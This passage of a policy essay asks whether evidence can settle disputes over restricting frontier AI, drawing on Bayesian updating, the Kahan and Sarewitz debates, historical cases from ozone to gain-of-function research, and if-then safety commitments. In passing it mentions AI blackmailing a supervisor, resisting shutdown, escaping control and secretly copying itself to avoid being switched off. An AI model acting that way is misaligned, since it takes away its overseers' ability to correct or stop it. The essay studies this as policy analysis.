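The sorting may also treat some value judgments as factual or causal disagreements. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm that employs Martin Casado, said that arguments for existential risk were untestable and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, described in detail how an AI might escape. The models classed the two men's root disagreements as factual and causal. But they were partly arguing about the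 standard of proof, which, as Rudner pointed out, depends on values. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good grounds for a belief.

In another pair, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI systems built to win people's intimacy as psychological and social "weapons of mass destruction". The models listed this as a fact, though the phrase, like "dangerous", condemns the thing it describes. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but their check covered the models' summaries of the arguments, not the separate step of sorting the disagreements between them.

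The sample is also narrow. The guests are people whom one host found interesting, and many of them build or study technology for a living. No statistical method can show what nurses or farmers would have said. The 7,526 pairs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, since they all come from the same 193 conclusions. Koçak and her colleagues allow for this repetition in their statistics.

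Finally, the share of disagreements that are about values doesn't measure how much those disagreements matter. If two people have one disagreement about causes and one about values, researchers might resolve the first and leave them just as divided about what to do.

### One discovery, two starting points

If the dispute about risk is mostly about causes and forecasts, strong evidence should help settle it, and Bayes' theorem shows how much. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing new evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

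Suppose researchers find evidence that is 44 times more likely if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe than if it isn't. A sceptic who starts with a 0.12% probability of catastrophe has odds of about 0.0012. Multiplying by 44 gives odds of 0.053, a probability of about 5%. A worried person who starts at 20% has odds of 0.25, which rise to 11, a probability of about 92%.

Both have updated correctly, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 20 to 87 percentage points. Both estimates are now above 5%, the sceptic's only just, so both people should support any restriction with a decision threshold of 5%. Before the discovery, only the worried person should have supported it.

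A second, independent discovery of the same strength would take the sceptic to 70% and the worried person to 99.8%. With enough evidence, they would agree about the risk as well. Reassuring evidence works the same way. If researchers discovered something 44 times more likely if AI was safe than if it wasn't, the worried person would fall from 20% to about 0.6%, and should then oppose the restriction too.

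The calculation assumes that both people give the evidence the same weight. If the sceptic thought the discovery was only four times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, he would end up at about 0.5% and still oppose the restriction. The adversarial collaboration gives reason to doubt that the two sides would agree on that ratio.

We can estimate how strongly each side would weigh the same evidence from their answers about METR. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. That implies the finding is about ten times more likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. The median worried participant's estimate would stay at 25%, which implies the finding is equally likely either way. This comparison is rough because the medians before and after the finding can come from different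 people. Some worried participants explained that the finding would be bad news about the models but good news about the testers, who would have caught the problem in time.

Participants sometimes disagreed even about whether an event should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The organisers asked how their estimate would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought that AI useful enough to cause it would be dangerous.

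Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two sides may also disagree because they imagine different events. If you ask what it would mean for an AI to resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system that defies a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that meets the definition on a technicality, so their answers could be very different. Once an incident had happened, both could look at the same logs, though they might still read them differently.

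### Evidence and identity

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people read evidence differently because they protect their standing in the groups they belong to. A person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but if all their friends disagree with it, they may lose some of those friends. So it can be in their interest to believe what their friends believe.

In 2012, Kahan and his colleagues reported that Americans who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided along cultural lines about the risks of climate change. In a later experiment, they showed people a table of numbers that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to read it correctly. When the same numbers were about gun control, their skill helped them mainly if the correct answer suited their politics.

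If this is right, better education and clearer reports could make a political dispute worse. But other researchers have had mixed results repeating the finding about numerical skill. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested it on a large sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

It is also hard to tell loyalty from ordinary prior belief. Someone with good reasons to think that a gun law works may sensibly suspect that a single table showing the opposite is a fluke. A sceptic who dismisses a report of a model blackmailing a fictional supervisor may be defending his friends' opinion, or he may have seen many such reports turn out to be less serious than they seemed. The adversarial collaboration doesn't show whether forecasters who say they would follow their peers are being loyal or regard their peers as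 well informed, though Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely.

Kahan's theory would become more relevant if people's attitudes to AI came to signal which party they belong to. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements which now rest on forecasts could become conflicts of identity. A sceptic who might be persuaded by a test result this year could then see it as the other party's propaganda.

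### Who changes their mind after a lecture?

People who haven't yet taken a side may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

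Eighty-nine people answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, since the average rose by only about six percentage points and most people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

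The study had no control group that heard a different talk or no talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker helped write the study. It also doesn't show whether the effect lasted beyond the evening. Still, arguments plausibly have the most effect on people who have heard few of them, and most voters have probably heard fewer than the Institute's 22 participants.

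The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards. It is easy to agree with this because calling something a priority doesn't commit anyone to giving anything up for it. Kestin and Soares did not ask the audience whether they wanted a pause or what they would give up for one.

### Would an accident create support for a ban?

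The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration distrusted theory but said that real demonstrations of danger would shift their views. If AI killed a large number of people and then an even larger number in a separate event, both by 2030, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. That is thirteen times their original estimate but still below a threshold of 3.3%.

The worried group gave contradictory answers. In a version of the question meant to take about an hour, its median estimate was 17% if the accidents happened and 23% if they didn't. In a ten-minute version, it was 37% if they happened and again 23% if they didn't. With 11 people and slightly different questions, this may mean very little. It may also reflect a real difficulty, because a deadly accident would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into controlling it.

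Fear of frontier AI might not lead to a ban. About 60% of the public supported the 2023 call for a six-month pause, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), but the companies did not pause. In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. These institutes can study the risks, but setting them up doesn't stop companies from training new models.

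For an accident to settle the question, people would also have to agree on what caused it, and they did not agree on the cause of the network failures of November 2026. Even if investigators traced an attack to an AI, one politician might call for a ban and another for more powerful AI to defend against the next attack. Others might blame a careless company and want to punish it while its competitors carried on. Or they might say that the warnings had been exaggerated, since everyone had survived.

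The accidents that frighten people most may be poor evidence about extinction. Suppose a medical chatbot gives thousands of patients the wrong dose of a drug and hundreds of them die. The public might well demand a ban, but such a mistake is about as likely whether or not a future superintelligence would kill everyone, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of that risk. If a few AI agents secretly copied themselves to another company's computers to avoid being switched off, nobody would die and the press might drop the story within a week, but the incident would be much better evidence that people could lose control of AI.

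## When evidence has ended policy disputes in other fields, and when it has not

In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and within a few years the argument was nearly over. Researchers have spent half a century studying whether executions deter murder, but Americans still disagree about the death penalty. A discovery about AI could nearly end a dispute or leave it unresolved, depending on what kind of dispute it is.

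### Tornadoes and abortion

In *Values*, Pielke (2012) uses a thought experiment to separate two kinds of dispute. Fifty people in an auditorium hear somebody shout that a tornado is coming, and they have to decide whether to go down to the basement. They all want to live, so a good weather report would end the discussion. If the same people had to decide whether to allow abortion in their town, no report could bring them to agree, because they disagree about what matters and not only about what is happening.

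Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, summarises the contrast by saying that people in tornado politics want a comprehensive analysis, while people in abortion politics want a selective one that helps their side. Pielke doesn't think either kind is better, but he thinks trouble starts when scientists treat a case of abortion politics as though it were tornado politics.

The tornado is also an easy case because going down to the basement takes only five minutes. As with the hiker's bottle, what people give up by taking the precaution matters too. If the fifty people were a theatre company, and cancelling tonight's performance would bankrupt them, they could all want to live and still disagree about whether to take shelter.

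A review of Pielke's book in American Scientist (2008) objects that the line between the two kinds of dispute moves as people learn more. It gives the example of race, where biology has removed an excuse for discrimination by showing that skin colour does not track significant differences in ability. The point about the excuse is fair, but most people who oppose discrimination would still oppose it if the biology had come out differently. The review's stem cell example is better. Scientists had found a way to reprogramme ordinary cells, which promised to reduce the need for embryos. If that worked, people could still disagree about the moral status of embryos but would have much less to fight over.

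### Four kinds of dispute

Pielke's thought experiment varies values and knowledge together. In the 1990s, the Dutch policy scholars Matthijs Hisschemöller and Robert Hoppe treated them separately. *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design* (Hoppe, 2017) describes a problem as a gap between what is and what ought to be, so people can be more or less certain about the "is" and more or less divided about the "ought". This table combines Hoppe's examples with the roles that Tuinstra and de Wit assign to scientists in each kind of dispute in *The Complexity of Environmental Problems*.

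| | People agree on values | People disagree on values |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is fairly certain | Paving roads, supplying clean water. Scientists solve the problem. | Abortion. Scientists can mediate. |
| Knowledge is uncertain | Traffic safety, obesity. Scientists act as advocates. | Global warming, nuclear power. Scientists help people to recognise the problem. |

The facts alone don't determine where a dispute belongs in this grid. Hoppe (2011), in *The social and political construction of public policy problems*, warns that different people will classify the same problem differently. He expects officials to prefer the top left, because they can hand a technical problem to experts and avoid a fight. They then risk solving a problem that nobody else thinks they have. In the AI dispute, each side can choose the place where its own case is strongest. A company that describes safety as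 an engineering challenge puts the dispute in the top left, while a campaigner who describes it as a choice about humanity's future moves it to the right.

### Questions that science can ask but not answer

In *Science and trans-science*, the physicist Weinberg (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for factual questions that scientists can state in scientific terms but cannot answer.

The best example in Alvin Weinberg's "Science and Trans-Science" concerns radiation. High doses cause mutations in mice, and if the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Regulators had decided that roughly this dose was acceptable each year. Detecting so small an effect directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and still 195 million at 60%.

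Very rare events raise the same difficulty. Engineers in Weinberg's day estimated a reactor's chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in ten million a year. To check that estimate, someone could run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years and would expect one accident if it was correct. The calculation was also suspect because nobody could prove that it covered every way a reactor could fail. Engineers could at least test the valves and transistors individually, but nobody has a list of components whose failures would together lead to extinction by AI.

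Weinberg also counted questions of value as trans-scientific, which stretches the term. A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, called for separating questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. The distinction matters for AI because science can never determine how much control people should give up in exchange for cures, but it may eventually determine whether people can use weaker AIs to check a stronger one.

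Weinberg advised scientists to answer the questions they could and leave the rest to other procedures. When America was considering a supersonic airliner, scientists could establish that more sunlight causes more skin cancer, but they could only partly determine whether the exhaust would thin the ozone layer. Weinberg thought that something like a court hearing, with experts on both sides, might help with that question. Politicians had to decide whether to build the aircraft.

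### Can research make a dispute worse?

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that politicians should deal with the values in dispute first, because research done in the middle of a political fight often deepens it.

One reason evidence can fail to end a dispute is that there are enough facts to support every side, which Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity". Somebody who wants to cut emissions can cite climate models that predict more extreme weather. Somebody who doesn't can cite research showing that storms do more damage mainly because more people have built houses in their path. Both sets of facts may be true, and there is no neutral way to weigh them against each other.

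In 2004, thermometers on the ground showed more warming than satellites did, and sceptics emphasised the difference. Sarewitz predicted that resolving it "would not really solve anything". Two years later, an American government report attributed most of the discrepancy to errors in the satellite and balloon data, but the politics of climate change continued much as before.

Sarewitz's next reason is that scientific disciplines tend to come with their own values. In 2001 Ignacio Chapela and David Quist reported that genes from genetically modified maize had got into native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, said the paper was worthless because it relied on a preliminary test. Allison Snow, an ecologist who studies how genes spread in the wild, also saw flaws but thought half of the paper was well supported. Sarewitz suggests that a geneticist thinks about what an inserted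 gene is meant to do, while an ecologist thinks about what it might do by accident. If so, removing everyone's financial interests would not remove the disagreement. The example is suggestive, but it is only one dispute, and Parrott's criticism of the test could be correct whatever his training led him to care about.

The last reason is that more research may not reduce uncertainty, which Sarewitz thinks often reflects how many sciences and institutions have become involved. His example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the American government planned to bury nuclear waste. The site's safety depended partly on how fast water seeps through the rock. Estimates in the early 1980s were 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Later work, paid for by the department that wanted to build the site, put the figure between 0.1 and 1, where it stayed for about a decade. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the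 department then dug a tunnel and found traces of Cold War bomb tests 300 metres down, which meant that some water had got there in under 50 years. Outside experts widened the range to between 1 and 30.

According to *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), the research cost $13 billion over 25 years and did nothing to reduce local opposition. President Obama suspended the project in 2009, which the article attributes to the influence of Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid of Nevada rather than to the site's geology.

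This is good evidence that research can fail to end a dispute, but weaker evidence that research makes one worse. Governments fund a lot of research on questions people already dispute, so bitter disputes and large research budgets would occur together even if the research did no harm. The same article says that the trouble at Yucca Mountain began in 1987, when Congress imposed the site on Nevada. The wider range of estimates was also an improvement, because the old range had been narrow and probably wrong.

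Research also sometimes reduces uncertainty after a long wait. Sarewitz pointed out that the official estimate of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for more than two decades. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C. But he could fairly reply that no government changed its policy because of the narrower range.

### Arguing about values first

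Sarewitz proposes a "quiet period" in deadlocked disputes, during which anyone who made a scientific claim in public would also have to declare their values and private interests in the matter. Politicians could then settle on some goals and ask scientists to help achieve them.

He finds the American presidential election of 2000 encouraging. The official margin in Florida was 537 votes, and machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots. A newspaper's recount later found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots one accepted. Experts might have argued about this for years, but the courts ended the political conflict in 36 days without establishing who had won more votes, and most people accepted the new president. The courts could do this because people already accepted their authority and because the losers would have another chance in four years, whereas nobody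 would have another chance after an existential catastrophe.

Better safety tests could not have settled the dispute over genetically modified food, because many opponents objected to it for other reasons. In many European countries, most people told researchers that they would not buy it even if it were safe, good for the environment and cheaper. But World Trade Organization rules allow a country to restrict it only on scientific grounds, so Europeans had to argue about safety even when they cared more about something else. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a similar dispute on the board of a food co-operative in Indiana. The biologists who shopped there agreed with the other members about pesticides and industrial farming but not about modified crops. It concludes that the dispute was really about whether food should be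 a commodity.

Arguing openly about values, as Sarewitz recommends, does not always settle a dispute more easily than arguing about facts. Abortion is the obvious counterexample, since people have argued about it in terms of values for decades and are no closer to agreeing.

People also sometimes need facts before they can say what they value. In 1970, nobody had a considered view about how to weigh the convenience of spray cans against the risk of skin cancer. Sarewitz accepts that science can reveal a problem, but he wants to move on to values soon afterwards. With AI that could be too soon, because a voter can hardly say how much medical progress she would give up to avoid a risk if she has no idea whether it is 0.1% or 20%.

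American Scientist adds that experts can calm a dispute about values by narrowing the choices. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed allowing experiments on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. No measurement shows that an embryo acquires rights on the fifteenth day, but the rule gave each side something definite and made British political debate on the subject much less heated.

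### Five disputes compared

Sarewitz calls the ozone treaty the most obvious candidate for a dispute that science resolved. The table compares it with four other disputes. For the death penalty, the "remedy" is abolition, and for abortion it is a ban.

| Dispute | Were the ends shared? | How costly was the remedy? | Who bore the cost? | What did new evidence change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Yes | Low, then moderate | A few chemical companies and their customers | It turned a partial cut into a phase-out |
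| Recombinant DNA | Mostly | Some delay and safer laboratories | The researchers | It relaxed the rules |
| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Disputed | Virologists, and everyone if the research was useful | Very little |
| Death penalty | No | Disputed | Victims' families, some say, and perhaps future victims | Little on deterrence, more on wrongful convictions |
| Abortion | No | Very high | Pregnant women | Some details of the law |

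### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer, and everyone agreed that skin cancer was bad.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the theory that they damage the ozone layer was still contested. Then little happened for several years. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century.

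Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, later wrote that the delegates had disregarded the ozone hole over Antarctica because nobody yet knew its cause. The decisive evidence came two weeks after they signed, when scientists announced that research flights into the hole had found that ozone fell where chlorine compounds rose. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA blamed CFCs for the hole and reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs entirely, and rich countries set up a fund to help poor ones pay.

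A theory and worrying model projections were therefore enough for a partial cut, but a ban required direct observation.

### Was it only the substitutes?

Sarewitz doubts that science ended the dispute over CFCs. On his account, it ended because companies had alternatives to sell. He points out that diplomats were ready to act before scientists had answered the main questions, and that the chemical company DuPont had invented substitutes for CFCs, so a phase-out came to serve its interests.

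Whether people give up a risky chemical seems to depend partly on how easily they can replace it. On weak evidence, the United States restricted ozone-depleting gases in spray cans, which could easily use other gases, but it left refrigerators alone because replacing their coolant was harder. The Montreal Protocol later covered methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. Californian strawberry growers had no replacement as good, and they kept getting exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 deadline, although the evidence against methyl bromide was no weaker than the evidence against refrigerator coolant. *The Trouble With Climate Science* gives another example, bisphenol A, a chemical in plastic bottles. Manufacturers began to drop it while its harmfulness was still disputed, because customers were worried and affordable alternatives existed.

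But the development of substitutes depended on the prospect of regulation. DuPont cut back its search for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Buyers would have had no reason to want a more expensive coolant if nobody had suspected the old one of causing harm.

The events of March 1988 are the best test. On 4 March, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. The NASA panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March the company announced that it would stop making them. Its substitutes had not become cheaper in between, but the evidence had changed. DuPont may also have been thinking of its profits, or of what Congress would do next, though Congress would itself have been reacting to the panel's report.

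Neither evidence nor the availability of a substitute explains these outcomes alone. When a cheap substitute exists, a restriction costs less, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it. Suspicion of harm was enough for bisphenol A, while for CFCs in refrigerators it took the discovery of the ozone hole.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might come to carry genes from a virus that causes tumours. In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked their colleagues to postpone some kinds of experiment. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines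 in 1976.

Later evidence was reassuring. A meeting of specialists in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium could not easily become an epidemic strain. Researchers then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The Institutes relaxed their rules from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. The public had also become more accepting. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some of the work at Harvard in 1976, but allowed it after a panel of local residents studied the question for several months.

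This is the clearest example of people restricting a technology, learning more and lifting the restriction. Conditions were favourable because the people who called for the delay were also subject to it, and they wanted both safety and science. They could also test for the feared harm on mice in a secure laboratory.

The organisers had limited the meeting to safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. That made agreement easier but left the other questions unresolved. When companies began growing modified organisms in fields and selling them as food, people argued again, this time about farming, ownership and nature, and the experiments on mice were irrelevant to those questions.

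### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists make viruses more contagious or more deadly to learn how a pandemic might begin, which is one form of gain-of-function research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted a year.

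In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. It then arranged for separate studies of the facts and the values. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, assessed the risks and benefits in about 1,000 pages, and the philosopher Michael Selgelid wrote an ethical analysis.

Both sides wanted to prevent pandemics, so by Pielke's test evidence should have been able to settle the dispute, but nobody could measure the danger. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing this work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier replied that with his precautions it would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Gryphon found too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes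 to estimate the absolute risk reliably, so it mostly compared the modified viruses with natural ones. It described the benefits but did not quantify them.

Selgelid treated acceptability as a matter of degree that depends on factors such as whether the risks are proportionate, whether they fall fairly on different people and whether the decision reflects the values of those affected. This clarified what officials had to judge, but he did not supply a formula for trading deaths against knowledge either, so the decision still required their judgment.

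The US government's advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and the government lifted its funding pause in December 2017. This was more an administrative decision than a resolution of the dispute. After Covid-19, many people suspected that a laboratory had caused the pandemic, and the dispute became more partisan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

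The exercise was still worth doing because it identified the minority of the research that was worth fighting about. But separating facts from values doesn't settle a dispute when the crucial question of fact is trans-scientific, meaning that science can't answer it.

### The death penalty

In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in America prevented about eight murders, and the government cited his work to the Supreme Court. A panel of the National Research Council found in 1978 that the evidence was not good enough to use. New studies appeared anyway, and one of the best known, from 2003, estimated that each execution prevented 18 murders.

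In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if an execution really saves 18 innocent people, a government that refuses to execute murderers is choosing to let those people die. They did not think the government could excuse itself by distinguishing between killing and letting die, since it is responsible for the results of the laws it chooses.

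Critics disputed both the evidence that executions deter murder and the moral conclusion drawn from it. John Donohue and Justin Wolfers showed that small changes in the statistical methods could make the estimated deterrent effect vanish or reverse. They also noted that murder in Canada, which has executed nobody since 1962, had risen and fallen with murder in the United States. Carol Steiker, a law professor at Harvard, replied that the moral conclusion would not follow even if the numbers were right. When a government executes someone, it kills on purpose, and she considered this a different kind of wrong from failing to prevent a murder.

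In 2012 the National Research Council reviewed the research again and concluded that the studies to date did not show whether capital punishment increased murder, reduced it or had no effect. It advised against using them to decide policy. The studies had mostly left out the other punishments that murderers faced, such as life in prison, and had relied on unsupported assumptions about how would-be murderers estimate their chances of execution.

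Hoppe groups capital punishment with abortion as a dispute where knowledge is fairly certain. The Council's finding suggests that capital punishment belongs in the bottom right of the grid, because people disagree about both the facts and the values. But the disagreement about facts may not matter much. When the psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross surveyed Californians in the 1970s, most supporters of the death penalty said they would still support it if it did not deter anyone, and most opponents said they would still oppose it if it did.

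Sunstein is an exception. His argument about the death penalty already depended on whether it deters murder, so he had a reason to follow the evidence. In 2008 he and Wolfers wrote that the evidence did not establish a deterrent effect.

Evidence of wrongful convictions moved more people. By January 2000 Illinois had executed 12 men since bringing back the death penalty and had released 13 from death row after courts threw out their convictions. Governor George Ryan, a Republican who supported capital punishment, suspended executions, and the state abolished them in 2011. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty disagree about whether the guilty deserve to die, but the wrongful convictions mattered to both because they already agreed that the innocent do not.

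### Abortion

Hoppe describes the Dutch abortion debate as one where a lack of knowledge was not the problem. A new, safe technique was available before politicians began to argue. They first discussed whether abortion was permissible at all, then under what conditions and after what consultation.

Facts have had a small role in the American dispute over abortion. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court let states ban most abortions once a fetus could survive outside the womb, which it said was usually at about 28 weeks. By 1992 better care for premature babies had brought this down to 23 or 24 weeks, so the same rule allowed bans earlier in pregnancy. But no doctor could show that survival outside the womb was the right place to draw the line. The Court overturned *Roe* in 2022 after its membership changed, rather than in response to a new discovery. In both 1975 and 2023, roughly half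 of Americans told Gallup that abortion should be legal only in certain circumstances.

### What the successes share

In the disputes over ozone and recombinant DNA, people wanted the same outcome and could begin with an inexpensive remedy. The few parties it burdened also had something to gain, since DuPont could sell new products and the biologists could keep the public's trust. The evidence directly measured what was in dispute and arrived within a few years.

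Each condition seems to matter. People in the dispute over gain-of-function research shared an end but lacked good measurements of the risk. The tobacco dispute had excellent measurements, but the remedy threatened a rich industry's whole business, and the industry delayed regulation for decades. Five or six cases can't prove a rule, especially as scholars tend to write about the same famous ones. But they suggest that judging whether evidence can settle a dispute by looking only at shared values, or only at the quality of the science, will give the wrong answer quite often.

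### Where frontier AI belongs

A tornado warning can settle whether to take shelter because everyone wants to survive. Evidence of AI risk might settle disputes in the same way, the argument goes, because nearly everyone fears extinction. Koçak and her colleagues found that people who disagree about the size of the risk mostly disagree about causes and forecasts. On this argument, if a reliable instrument could show the danger coming, they would all act to protect themselves.

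The argument for treating AI restrictions like abortion, as a dispute that evidence can't settle, is that restrictions would require a large sacrifice and people disagree about what they would be giving up. A patient may believe that a pause would delay a treatment they need to survive. Some people may regard a world without AI minds as a great loss, while others may think it would be worse to have a world run by them. Evidence about how often models misbehave does not help people choose between these futures.

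At present the dispute over AI resembles the one over gain-of-function research more closely than either of the other cases. Each side says its policy is the one that prevents disaster. Krueger wants a moratorium to stop anyone building a dangerous system, and Amodei wants careful companies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. The crucial probability is trans-scientific, at least for now. The AI forecasters' estimates of 0.12% and 20% differ by a factor of about 170, whereas Fouchier's figure and his critics' differed by a factor of millions, though these were not estimates of quite the same thing. But far more money is at stake in AI than in ferret flu research, and those who would bear the cost of a restriction include some of the richest companies in the world.

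### A short wait and a permanent ban

All this assumes that there is one dispute about restricting AI. There are several, because the cost changes with the restriction.

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is fairly close to the tornado case. Users would get a better model two or three months late, and hardly anyone's idea of a good future depends on those months. The argument should therefore be about whether testers could find anything useful in that time and whether rivals abroad would wait too. Researchers can study the first question by trying a waiting period, as Anthropic has begun to do with its 14-day version.

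An opponent could point to flu research, where a 60-day pause lasted a year. The agency in Amodei's proposal could also extend its waiting period. The proposal remains a small burden only if people trust the wait to end. If companies expect repeated extensions, they will fight the waiting period as they would a moratorium, which would be justified from their point of view.

A ten-year pause falls between these cases, and which one it more closely resembles depends partly on substitutes. If the narrow systems and existing models that Hendrycks would still allow could supply most of the medical benefits expected from frontier AI, people would lose much less from a pause, and the dispute would resemble the one over CFCs. Otherwise, patients would have much more to lose, like the strawberry growers. Biologists could investigate this without studying whether AI is dangerous. Advocates of a pause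 may therefore help their case more by showing that narrow systems can find drugs than by reporting another instance of a model misbehaving.

The dispute over a permanent ban is much closer to the one over abortion. A permanent ban would hold whatever people later learned about safety, so its supporters can't defend it only by saying that the systems are dangerous now. They have to argue either that superintelligence could never be made safe enough, which is a very strong forecast, or that people should not build it even if it were safe, which is a value premise. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is different because evidence could satisfy one of its two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

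Only overwhelming evidence of danger would make a permanent ban a case of tornado politics, in which people share a goal and evidence can settle what to do. Until such evidence exists, both sides have reasons to blur the difference between a permanent ban and a 60-day wait. People who want a ban can present it as ordinary caution, which nearly everybody supports, and people who oppose the wait can present it as the first step towards a ban, which many people fear. A legislature can resist both tactics by voting on the wait and the ban separately.

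## Thresholds agreed before the evidence arrives

A legislature could also vote on a restriction before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Suppose the family of the 84-year-old driver had agreed, a year before his eye test, that he would stop driving once he couldn't read a number plate at the legal distance. They would have decided how bad his sight must be for other people's safety to outweigh his independence, before anyone knew how bad it was. The optician's result would then have determined whether he should stop driving, provided he accepted the test and kept his word.

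Some people want to do the same for frontier AI through conditional commitments, which are promises to restrict development if specified evidence appears.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first such policy for frontier AI in September 2023. Eleven other companies later adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, popularised the name "if-then commitments" in 2024. Under a typical commitment, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, then its developer must make sure customers can't get that help from it.

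A sceptic who is sure that no model will ever reach the threshold gives up nothing by agreeing to it, and a worried person gets a promise of action if one does. They don't have to agree first on how likely that is. But people may sign because they never expect to have to act, in which case their signatures are weak evidence of what they will do if a model reaches the threshold.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with products, because a mature understanding of the risks could take decades. He accepts that the early versions will be vague and poorly justified, and would rather critics ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the open questions. This is a good way to learn, but it conflicts with the aim of settling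 the value question in advance, because a company that is free to revise its commitments whenever it learns something can also revise them when they become hard to keep.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, each promised to choose and publish their own thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

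### Capability and risk

A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, while a risk threshold specifies how likely a certain amount of harm is, given the safeguards and the people who might misuse the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model is at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. Testers can check whether a model can do this, but they can't learn from the test how many hospitals or banks somebody will attack with it.

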